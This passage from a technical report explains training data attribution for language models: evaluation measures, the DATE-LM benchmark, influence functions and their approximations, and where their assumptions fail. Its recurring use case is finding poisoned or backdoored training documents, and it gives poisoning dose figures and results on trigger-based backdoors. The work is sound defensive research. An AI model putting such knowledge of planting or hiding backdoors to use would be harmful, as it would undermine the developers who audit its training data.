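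A good LDS on random subsets doesn't guarantee that a method can find a few poisoned documents. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents in a corpus of a million, and 250 are enough to create the backdoor. A random half of the corpus will contain about 250 of them, with a count between 228 and 272 in 95% of cases. Nearly every retrained model will have learned the backdoor to a similar degree, so differences between the models will come mostly from the other documents. A method could give every poisoned document a score of zero and still predict those differences well. If each subset leaves out only 1% of the corpus, about 495 of the 500 remain, and the test is even less useful for checking whether a method can find them.

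The sum in step 4 also assumes that the effects of training examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a model of training data that allows for interactions between examples. In one test, its direct predictions had a correlation of 0.164 with the results of retraining, but when the model was reduced to one additive score per group of data, its LDS was only 0.031. Poison that works only above a certain dose involves this kind of interaction.

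### Tail-patch and retrieval measures

Nobody can pretrain a large model hundreds of times to check a ranking, so Chang and colleagues used the extra training step described above to compute what they call the tail-patch score. Starting from the finished model, they take one step on a single top-ranked example, measure the rise in the query's probability, and undo the step. They average this rise over the top ten examples and all queries.

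The tail-patch score takes little compute and tests the real model. But it measures the effect of seeing an example again at the end of training, which can differ from the effect the example had when the model first learned from it. If a backdoored model already gives the planted text a probability of 0.98, one more step can add at most 0.02, even on a document that helped to cause the backdoor. The score also somewhat favours gradient methods, because they compute something close to the effect of one small step. TrackStar had the best tail-patch scores in Chang and colleagues' comparison, but in Quirke and colleagues' test on a fine-tuned GPT-2, its LDS of 0.184 was the lowest of four methods.

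Retrieval measures need no training, but somebody has to know which documents are the right ones. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first right document. If the first right documents for three queries rank 1st, 4th and 10th, the mean reciprocal rank is

$$\frac{1+0.25+0.1}{3}=0.45$$

Recall at 10 is usually the share of the correct documents that appear in the top ten. Chang and colleagues use a looser version that counts a fact as found if at least one correct document appears there. One document may be enough for a citation, but cleaning a poisoned dataset requires finding nearly all of them. A high mean reciprocal rank is weak evidence that a method can support a clean-up, because it depends only on the rank of the first correct document.

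The number of competing documents also affects these measures, so a result from a small pool is weak evidence of how well a method will search a whole corpus. Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact came with 300 distractors and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

### Removal, retraining and planted examples

The most direct check is to remove the top-ranked examples, retrain and see whether the behaviour goes away. Ladhak and colleagues did this with a model whose news summaries mentioned people who weren't in the articles. It made this error in 18.1% of summaries. Removing the 20,000 training examples that their method ranked highest cut the rate to 11.9%, and removing 50,000 cut it to 5.2%. Removing the 50,000 that TracIn ranked highest left it at 17.9%.

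Removing examples and retraining can rank attribution methods differently from counting the supporting examples each method finds. *DATE-LM* includes an older fact-tracing test in which BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples in its top 50 for a 1-billion-parameter model, while LESS found 17%. But when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained the model, it still answered correctly 49% of the time without BM25's examples and 37% without LESS's. LESS's examples therefore mattered more to the model, although fewer of them stated the fact.

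A removal test needs a control, because any retraining changes some outputs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on biosecurity material and then retrained it without the 10% of tokens that seemed to contribute most to its knowledge. Its loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%, so the amount of data removed would not by itself explain the result.

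If removing the top-ranked documents doesn't change the behaviour, the ranking may be wrong, or remaining copies of those documents may have been enough to produce it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) uses the LDS alongside a brittleness test, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before the prediction changes. This count partly separates the two cases. If removal does change the behaviour, the investigator knows that the removed examples mattered as a group, but not which ones mattered or why. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that filtering by influence raised or lowered a model's misalignment as intended, but the researchers couldn't identify what distinguished the influential examples, and the most influential ones differed between models.

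For poisoning, the most relevant test is whether a method can recover planted examples, such as the changed place names. This is easier when the examples stand out. If they are the only toxic text in the dataset, a method can find them by subject or tone without estimating their effect on the model. A fair test adds harmless examples that look like the planted ones and compares the method with plain text search.

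### One model or the average model

Training involves randomness, so what a model would have done without certain documents can mean two things. It can mean how many new models trained on the reduced data would behave on average, or how this particular model would have behaved with the same random seed, meaning the same starting parameters and the same order of the remaining data. The LDS in its usual form tests predictions of the average.

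Ilyas and Engstrom show what this means for accuracy. Let $f$ be the query's value after one retraining, $\hat f$ the method's prediction and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over random seeds. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2}_{\text{reducible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

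Suppose the retrained models give a passage an average log-probability of −43, with a standard deviation of 2, and the method predicts −42. The reducible squared error is 1 and the irreducible squared error is 4. A better method that predicts from the data alone could remove only the reducible error, because the data didn't cause the rest.

Fixing the seed removes the irreducible part, and Ilyas and Engstrom call this setting single-model attribution. Their method, MAGIC, gets close to a perfect LDS in this setting. A method designed to predict the average may do worse there because it misses variation it wasn't designed to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom also point out that perfect predictions for single models would yield perfect predictions of the average, since one can average them over seeds, but the reverse isn't true.

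An investigator asking why a deployed chatbot produced a certain output needs an answer about that one model, while a developer deciding whether a cleaned dataset is safe for a new model needs an answer about the average across training runs. The two answers can differ widely, as the variation between Hu and colleagues' training runs showed. But outsiders rarely have the starting parameters and exact data order needed to replay a particular run.

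The scores also depend on the training run. *f-INE* (2025) found that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK gave inconsistent scores when the order of the data changed. In one comparison, the same example scored high when it came early in training and much lower when it came later. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how an example changes the whole spread of outcomes across training runs. In a small regression task, removing one data point hardly moved the average prediction but made the retrained models disagree far more. A score based on the average would have missed this effect, and could also miss poison that takes hold in only some training runs.

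### The DATE-LM benchmark

*DATE-LM*, published in July 2025, compares attribution methods on practical tasks because calculating an LDS for large models takes too much compute. The tasks are choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples in a fine-tuning set, and tracing false facts. The main models are Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. The number before the "B" in each name is the parameter count in billions.

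The simplest gradient method, Grad-Dot, takes the dot product of the gradients of the query and the training example. Grad-Sim compares only the directions of the gradients. LESS does too, but it also corrects for the scaling that the optimiser applies during training. EK-FAC and DataInf approximate influence functions. MATES trains a small model to predict influence, and the benchmark uses it only to select pretraining data. The benchmark doesn't include TRAK. The baselines include BM25 and Rep-Sim, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts. None of the baselines estimates effects on the model.

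For data selection, each method chose a tenth of a pool of web text for a short extra stage of pretraining. When this stage started from the later of two checkpoints, random selection averaged 49.8% on seven standard tests. Grad-Sim and BM25 both averaged 50.3%, although selecting and training with Grad-Sim took about eleven times as much computation. The best average, 50.6%, came from a classifier that rates how educational a page is. Different seeds changed these averages by up to 0.1 points, so most of the gaps between methods are small. In fine-tuning, Grad-Sim did worse than random selection on all three target tests.

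The table shows results on the other two tasks for the 8-billion-parameter model, which was too large for EK-FAC and DataInf because they are so computationally demanding. WildGuard is a ready-made classifier of harmful text. The two detection columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three unsafe datasets.

| Method | Detecting unsafe data | The same, with similar-looking safe data added | False facts: recall at 50 | False answers left after removal and retraining |
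|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 | – | – |
| BM25 | – | – | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 | 32.5% |
| Grad-Sim | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 | 23.0% |

The safe data in the second column are mostly refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style. Adding them lowered the scores of every method that compares gradients or representations, so Rep-Sim's near-perfect score in the first column is probably due largely to surface resemblance. WildGuard's score barely fell because it classifies answers by whether they are harmful. But a classifier that detects harm in general can't be expected to flag a planted preference or a false but harmless fact.

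For false facts, Rep-Sim and Grad-Sim were equally good at finding the corrupted examples. But after removal and retraining, the false answers remained in 20.2% of cases with Rep-Sim and only 1.0% with Grad-Sim. Grad-Dot did worse than BM25 on both measures, so using gradients does not guarantee good results. All these percentages come from prompts that the original model had answered falsely every time. Some of those answers would probably have changed after any retraining, but the comparison has no baseline that removes random examples to measure this.

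Removal was less conclusive for unsafe data. When the researchers removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, the share of severely unsafe answers to one set of prompts fell from 40.7% to 22.7%. Removing WildGuard's choices instead lowered it to 27.3%. On another set, removing Rep-Sim's top 30 raised the share from 60.0% to 74.0%, even though its detection score of 0.98 means nearly all 30 must have been unsafe. Chance in retraining is more likely to explain this rise than unsafe data making the model safer, so the smaller gap between LESS and WildGuard isn't reliable either.

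*DATE-LM* concludes that no method is best on every task and that simple baselines are often competitive. An investigator should therefore run BM25 and a content classifier alongside any gradient method, especially since both need little compute, but shouldn't treat agreement between methods as proof. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another, and the level of agreement depended on the task. When different kinds of method did agree, it appeared to be partly because of shared words and quirks of the prompt format. A document that two methods rank first may therefore rank there because of its wording, and only removing it and retraining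 can establish whether it caused the output.

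## Influence functions and how they are computed for large models

An influence function estimates a document's leave-one-out effect from the trained model, without retraining. Removing the document is the same as lowering its weight in the training loss from 1 to 0. The method uses gradients at the trained parameters to calculate how a small reduction in that weight would change the model's behavior on the query, then extrapolates linearly to full removal.

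### From a change in weight to a change in the query

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the total loss $\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Now give one example, $m$, a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the total becomes

$$\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)$$

The minimum moves slightly towards parameters that suit example $m$. The gradient is zero at any minimum, so the new one satisfies

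$$\sum_i \nabla\ell_i(\theta)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta)=0$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon=0$, shows how fast the minimum moves. With $H$ as the Hessian of the total loss,

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell_m(\theta^*)=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla\ell_m(\theta^*)$$

The chain rule then gives the effect on the query $f$:

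$$\mathcal I(m)=\frac{df}{d\epsilon}=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_m(\theta^*)$$

The gradient on the right is the example's push on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The query gradient converts the parameter change into a change in the query.

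A positive influence means extra weight on the example raises the query. Examples that support a suspect passage therefore have positive influence if the query is the passage's log-probability, and negative influence if it is the passage's loss. Removing an example changes its weight by −1, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is $-\mathcal I(m)$. Some papers omit the minus sign in the influence formula, which reverses the sign of every score.

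### A worked example with two words

A word-count model has seen "Paris" 8 times and "Rome" 2 times after the same words. It gives "Rome" a probability of 0.2, and the loss on "Rome" is $-\log 0.2=1.609$. Take that loss as the query. The model needs only one parameter, the log-odds of "Rome". The gradient of the loss on "Rome" with respect to it is $-(1-0.2)=-0.8$, and the Hessian of the total loss over the ten examples is $10\times0.2\times0.8=1.6$. The influence of one "Rome" example is therefore

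$$-(-0.8)\times\frac{1}{1.6}\times(-0.8)=-0.4$$

Here retraining just means counting again, so the predictions are easy to check.

| Examples removed | Predicted change in loss on "Rome" | True change |
|---|---|---|
| One "Paris" | −0.1 | −0.105 |
| One "Rome" | +0.4 | +0.588 |
| Both "Rome" | +0.8 | infinite |

Removing one "Rome" lowers the probability to 1/9 and raises the loss to 2.197. After both are removed, the model gives "Rome" a probability of zero. The straight-line prediction can't reproduce this because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

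More data improves the estimate for a single example. With 80 and 20 occurrences, the predicted effect of removing one "Rome" is 0.040 and the true effect is 0.041. But the predicted effect of removing all twenty is still 0.8, while the true effect is infinite. Influence functions can be accurate for each document but badly wrong for a group that supplies all the evidence for an output, as a set of poisoned documents often does.

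### Why the Hessian needs an approximation

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it has $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which take up about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The time to invert a matrix also grows with the cube of its width.

The Hessian may be singular, and so have no inverse, because large networks have directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that the loss can curve downwards in some directions, and that the derivation assumes the model has been trained to a minimum, which developers rarely do.

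The usual repair has two parts. The Gauss-Newton approximation $G$ treats the model's outputs as linear in the parameters, and keeps only the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. It never curves downwards. For a language model one can estimate it by sampling tokens from the model's own predictions, computing the gradient $g$ for each sample, and averaging $gg^{\top}$. Damping then adds a small number $\lambda$ to every diagonal entry, which guarantees an inverse:

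$$\mathcal I(m)\approx-\nabla f^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell_m$$

Damping multiplies the contribution to the score from a direction with curvature $c$ by $c/(c+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$, a direction with curvature 100 keeps 99% of its contribution, and one with curvature 0.01 keeps 1%. The value of $\lambda$ therefore determines how much the flat directions contribute to the score.

These repairs also change what the formula estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped version approximates the effect of training the model further with extra weight on the example, while penalising large changes in its parameters or in its outputs on other data. This differs from the effect of retraining from scratch.

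Influence functions require only the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient, not the full inverse. This product is a single vector, which one can compare with each training gradient by a dot product. Koh and Liang computed it with an iterative method called LiSSA, which must be rerun for every query and can take thousands of steps, each of which requires at least as much computation as a gradient.

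### K-FAC and EK-FAC

James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) in 2015 to speed up training. It uses two assumptions to make the matrix small enough to invert. The first is that different layers don't interact, so each layer has its own block of the matrix.

The other assumption concerns the inside of a layer, which turns $M$ input numbers into $P$ output numbers through an $M\times P$ table of weights. For one token, the gradient of each weight is an input multiplied by the gradient at an output. K-FAC treats inputs and output gradients as statistically independent. The layer's block then splits into two small matrices,

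$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes S$$

where $A$ describes how the inputs vary together and $S$ does the same for the output gradients. The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Its inverse is simply $A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its full block would have 281 trillion entries. $A$ and $S$ have 33.6 million between them.

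EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version of K-FAC, keeps K-FAC's directions of curvature but remeasures the curvature along each one, using gradients summed over whole sequences. This partly corrects for treating the tokens in a sequence as independent. EK-FAC stores $M\times P$ more numbers than K-FAC, which brings the total for a square layer to three times the layer's own size. Damping only requires adding $\lambda$ to each measured curvature.

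Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster over several queries, while a plain dot product of gradients was less accurate than both. They measured accuracy against the penalised response described above, so the test supports EK-FAC's approximation of the inverse but doesn't show that the scores predict retraining.

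### What EK-FAC found in 2023

Computing a gradient for every sequence in a pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two methods to avoid this. For some queries, they first selected the 10,000 sequences whose distinctive words overlapped most with the query's, which biases the results towards shared wording. For other queries, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, and compressed the query gradients so that many queries could share one scan. They included only the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters.

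They compared models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. As with the shutdown reply, the top sequences for the smallest model often shared only words with the query, while those for the largest shared its subject or reasoning. One query was a solution to an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips. For the smallest model, a highly ranked sequence came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable. For the largest, the second-ranked sequence calculated an average number of friends step by step. For queries about simple facts, though, even the smallest model's top sequences often stated the answer.

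In larger models, training sequences also had more influence on text in other languages. Grosse and colleagues took the ten English sequences with the most influence on the shutdown reply, then translated the query into Korean and Turkish. The same sequences had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. An investigator who searches only in the language of a suspect output could therefore miss some of the training sequences that contributed to it.

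A sequence had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. If the same holds for planted falsehoods, a document stating that Canada is the home of caciocavallo would have little influence on an answer that names the cheese before Canada.

Influence was spread across many training sequences, and individual scores were small. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare. Adding a copy of a sequence with a score of 0.1 would make the whole answer only about 11% more likely.

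In this study, some high-ranking sequences looked irrelevant and got nearly all their influence from a few tokens. The researchers marked these sequences as spurious and usually left them out of their examples, though they said it was unclear whether the influence was real or came from errors in the method. A poisoned document might look the same if most of its influence comes from a short trigger, so an investigator shouldn't discard such sequences without reading them.

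### Storing small gradients with LoGra

EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the inverse, but not for the training gradients. For an 8-billion-parameter model, storing one gradient at two bytes per number takes 16 GB. Storing the gradients for a billion tokens, split into passages of 512 tokens, would take about 31 petabytes, so users of EK-FAC normally recompute them for each batch of queries. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* that recomputing the gradients once over a full pretraining corpus often costs more than $1 million.

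Their method, LoGra, shrinks each gradient before storing it. If the matrix $Q$ maps a full gradient to a short list of $k$ numbers, the influence becomes

$$\mathcal I(m)\approx-(Q\nabla f)^{\top}(QHQ^{\top})^{-1}(Q\nabla\ell_m)$$

The matrix in the middle is now only $k\times k$, but a $Q$ that maps 8 billion parameters to about 4,000 numbers would take 128 TB. Each layer's gradient comes from multiplying the layer's inputs by its output gradients, so LoGra shrinks these two separately and multiplies the results, without forming the full gradient. The two sets of projection matrices take about 1 GB.

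Choe and colleagues compared the speed and storage needs of EK-FAC and LoGra on one A100 GPU, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. EK-FAC scored 12 pairs of query and training passage per second, while LoGra scored 79,000. At those rates, 256 queries would take EK-FAC 11,300 hours. LoGra would take less than two hours, after about 59 hours to compute and store the small gradients. Those gradients filled 3.5 TB, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's matrices. The comparison is somewhat unfair to EK-FAC because it processed four queries at a time, while LoGra processed 256. Compressing the query gradients, as Grosse and colleagues did, would probably narrow the gap.

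In retraining tests on small models, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than the other methods. On large models, Choe and colleagues could only judge whether the top passages looked relevant. For Llama's description of a device for manipulating dreams, the top passage was an article about inducing lucid dreams. With the weaker Pythia-1.4B, the top passages more often had no visible connection to the output.

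### TrackStar and facts in an 8-billion-parameter model

TrackStar, the 2024 method of Chang and colleagues, extended stored gradients to a complete pretraining corpus of 160 billion tokens. It processes the loss gradient of each passage, and of the query, in four steps:

1. Divide each component by its typical size, which the optimiser already estimates during training. This stops a few unusually active parameters from dominating.
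2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection, with the same two-sided shortcut as LoGra.
3. Correct for curvature with a Gauss-Newton matrix $R$ in the compressed space.
4. Scale the result to length 1.

With $V$ for the optimiser's estimates of the squared gradients and $Q$ for the projection, the first three steps are

$$g'=R^{-1/2}\,Q\,\frac{\nabla\ell}{\sqrt V}$$

and the score is the dot product of the two scaled vectors, $g'/\lVert g'\rVert$. A positive score marks a passage that makes the query text more likely. Chang and colleagues estimated $R$ mostly from the queries themselves. All their queries used fixed sentence templates, and this choice reduces the weight of whatever the templates have in common, leaving more weight for the particular fact.

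Scaling the gradients to length 1 made the largest difference. Without any of the corrections, the mean reciprocal rank on Wikipedia sentences was 0.064. Scaling alone raised it to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365. Long passages have large gradients, so without scaling they rank high for almost any query. However, a scaled score depends on the direction of a gradient but not its size, so adding up the scores of several documents no longer estimates the effect of removing them.

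In a search of the whole corpus of 365 million passages, as in the Wikipedia test, BM25 found passages stating the fact more often than TrackStar did, but TrackStar's passages influenced the model more. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for TrackStar. The tail-patch score was 2.11 percentage points for TrackStar and 0.83 for BM25.

The gap between the two kinds of evidence narrowed as models grew and trained for longer, because more of the influential passages stated the fact. For facts with between 100 and 1,000 mentions in the corpus, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and about the same share at least partly matched one of the names in it. For the most common facts, fewer of the top passages stated the fact. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such facts early, so passages that state them produce only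 small gradients by the end of training.

Repetition produced some of the errors. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one of the top passages was a web page that repeated a notice about which languages an entry was available in. Each repetition adds a little to the passage's gradient, so a repetitive passage can outrank a better source.

### Bayesian influence functions

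Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They start from the trained model and repeatedly take a small training step, pull the parameters back towards their trained values, and add random noise. This produces many slightly different models that all fit the training data fairly well. They record the loss on the training example and the value of the query under each model, and then compute

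$$\mathcal I(m)=-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_m(\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

Suppose the query is the loss on a suspect passage. If this loss and the loss on a training example rise and fall together across the sampled models, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so giving the example more weight would make the passage more likely. When the loss surface is a simple bowl, the main term of this formula is the damped influence function. Without damping, this term is again −0.4 for one "Rome" example in the word-count model. On more irregular surfaces, the covariance also reflects features that a single Hessian misses.

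The method can also calculate the influence of every training token on every query token in the same run. In a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it linked "She" to its French translation "elle" and "3" to "three". This could help find a few poisoned words in an otherwise ordinary document. EK-FAC can also divide a document's influence among its tokens, but in its standard form it gives each token's effect on the query as a whole.

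Evidence for its accuracy on text is weak so far. On an image classifier, it predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC but took about five times as long. On a 14-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, its best LDS after a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain dot product of gradients. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from language models and expect better samplers to close it.

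On larger language models, Kreer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured only the computation required. Their Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models, but the job involved just 18 queries and 400 training sequences, too few to justify the work of fitting EK-FAC's matrices. The method also ran every candidate sequence through 2,000 sampled models, so scoring a whole pretraining corpus that way would mean processing it 2,000 times. They gave the method's limits as models of about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens of data. It is better suited to examining a short list produced by another method.

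ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, refines EK-FAC's estimate with an iterative solver. The solver corrects errors that come from treating layers as separate. According to Kreer and colleagues, this takes hundreds of extra steps per query.

### Storage and computing costs

The table compares the main methods. The storage figures for EK-FAC, LoGra and TrackStar all come from models with 8 billion parameters.

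| Method | Work before the first query | Storage | Work for each new query | Largest reported search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fit matrices for each layer | 89 GB | Compute gradients of all candidates, unless queries share a scan | 52 billion parameters, about 5 billion tokens |
| LoGra | Compute and compress all training gradients | 3.5 TB for 1 billion tokens | Read stored gradients | 8 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens |
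| TrackStar | Compute and compress all training gradients | 87 TB for 160 billion tokens | Read stored gradients | 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens |
| Bayesian | None | Recorded losses only | Run all candidates through every sampled model | About 3 billion parameters, 50 million tokens |

Much of the work in 2026 tries to reduce the storage and computation that training gradients require. *LoRIF* (2026) treats storing or recomputing them as a bottleneck separate from the Hessian. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to store them in compressed form, so that later queries need no new pass over the training data. TrackStar's index uses about 32 bits for each stored number. With one bit each, it would shrink from 87 TB to less than 3 TB, although the lower precision could make the ranking less accurate.

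Another approach avoids computing gradients for the training examples. If the query is a loss, swapping the query and the training example in the influence formula gives the same result. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses this symmetry. Its method adjusts the model to make the generated text more likely, and separately to make it less likely, and measures how the loss on each training example changes. Computing a loss takes much less work than computing a gradient, but each new output requires another pass over the candidate training examples.

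Researchers still differ in how much accuracy they give up to save computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, uses damped EK-FAC and scales the scores so that sentences with large gradients don't dominate. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* leaves out the Hessian, which it says takes a great deal of computation to estimate, and compares only the directions of gradients at the final checkpoint.

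The program by Quirke and colleagues can either store training gradients or score them on the fly. In the second method, it computes each gradient, scores it against queries chosen in advance, and discards it. This method needs little storage and no compression, so it suits an investigator who has a single suspect output. Storing the gradients is worthwhile when more queries are likely, for example because the investigator may want to reword the query after seeing the first ranking.

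## Where the assumptions fail for text generators

The influence formula correctly predicts the effect of retraining without a document if six assumptions hold:

- Training has reached a minimum.
- The Hessian has an inverse, and the method approximates it well.
- The order of the data, the optimiser and earlier stages of training make no difference.
- Removing the data is a small change.
- The effects of separate documents add up.
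- One gradient per document represents what all its tokens taught.

A simple classifier with a penalty on large parameters comes close to meeting the six assumptions, but language models violate all of them to some degree. Some violations make an attribution score less accurate, while others make it measure something other than what the investigator wanted to know.

### Training stops before a minimum

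The derivation assumes that the total gradient is zero, which is correct only at a minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before reaching one, to save compute or avoid overfitting. If someone then resumes training without one document, much of the change in the parameters comes from the extra training rather than from the missing document.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much this matters. They retrained small networks from scratch without one example, then changed the procedure step by step until it matched the influence estimate:

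1. Start from the finished parameters instead of the original starting point.
2. Penalise movement away from the finished parameters, which is the effect of damping.
3. Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the finished model's predictions, so that the finished parameters count as a minimum.
4. Replace the curved response to the removal with a straight line.
5. Solve the resulting equations approximately.

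Measured by how much each step changed the networks' outputs, steps 1 to 3 accounted for most of the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining. In a two-layer language model, step 3 made the largest difference.

Only steps 4 and 5 introduce errors of calculation. The others change the question, and Bae and colleagues call the answer to the new question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the finished parameters, $N$ the number of training examples, and $D_i$ a measure of how far the predictions on example $i$ have moved from the finished model's. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimises

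$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i D_i(\theta,\theta^s)-\epsilon\,\ell_m(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

Removing example $m$ corresponds to $\epsilon=1/N$. The middle term favours a higher loss on that example, while the other two keep the predictions and parameters close to where they were. The usual estimate therefore describes the effect of making the finished model partly forget a document, rather than the effect of training without it.

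The PBRF can differ greatly from the result of retraining from scratch. For five image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, influence estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with retraining. Each figure comes from removing just 20 examples, one at a time, so the correlations with retraining are noisy, but the gap is large.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents the PBRF as a response to the poor performance of the original formula. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton score as the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true of the slope at $\epsilon=0$, but extending that slope to full removal still brings in the error from step 4. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. An investigator can also use it to help decide which documents to read first.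 However, agreement with the PBRF is not evidence about whether a new model trained without those documents would behave better.

### The Hessian has no reliable inverse

Grosse and colleagues point out that when the Hessian is singular, the minimum has no unique response to a change in the data. A model retrained from a new starting point may end up at a different minimum, which can't be predicted from an estimate made around the old one.

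Damping avoids this problem by selecting the response closest to the finished parameters. Bae and colleagues found that more damping made the equations easier to solve and the straight-line estimate more accurate, but moved the answer further from the result of ordinary retraining. The strength of damping can change a ranking, so it is worth checking whether the top documents stay the same at several strengths.

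### The 2024 tests on large language models

Early work on influence functions for large language models focused on making them fast enough. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether these functions found the right data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7b-instruct with LoRA on datasets containing harmful or poisoned examples. They expected the harmful examples to matter most for a harmful answer, and the poisoned examples with the same trigger to matter most for a triggered answer.

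The table shows how often a method's top choice was the expected kind. The gradient methods are DataInf, LiSSA and a plain dot product without the Hessian. The last column shows Rep-Sim, which compares internal representations.

| Test | Gradient methods, Llama | Gradient methods, Mistral | Representations, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the dataset | 92.5–95.0% | 82.5–92.5% | 97.5–100% |
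| Harmful data, 8% of the dataset | 0.1–7.3% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0–97.7% |
| Ten kinds of sentence transformation | 14.0–39.0% | 32.0–54.1% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 94.0–96.0% | 100% |
| Backdoor with one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 79.0–82.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors with five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 16.3–20.0% | 95.7–100% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, the gradient methods were right less often on Llama than the 8% expected from random choice. DataInf's top-ranked example for an answer about insider trading was a harmless list of ways to recycle paper.

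These tests favour methods that match texts by subject. The harmful examples differed from the harmless ones in topic and tone, and the researchers added no harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones. When *DATE-LM* later added such examples, representation matching's score fell sharply. Li and colleagues also checked usefulness by fine-tuning new models on only the examples each method had selected. Models trained on the gradient methods' selections did worse on the sentence transformations and an emotion-recognition test. On arithmetic, all the selections worked about as well as the full dataset.

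One of their explanations for the poor results is that approximating the inverse Hessian loses the information it should add. If the Hessian $H$ has low rank, meaning that most directions are flat, they argue that damping makes the inverse almost the same in every direction:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

The score is then just a dot product of gradients, and LiSSA's results were nearly identical to the plain dot product's. But low rank isn't enough to justify the approximation. In a direction with curvature 100 and damping of 1, the true inverse is about 0.01, while the approximation gives 1. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, the training gradients lie entirely in directions that have curvature, so those are the directions that matter. The near-identical results may mean that the damping was too strong or that LiSSA's estimate was poor.

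Li and colleagues also blame uncertain convergence. The gradient methods' accuracy fluctuated during fine-tuning, and the parameters kept changing after the losses had settled. This fits what Bae and colleagues found in smaller networks.

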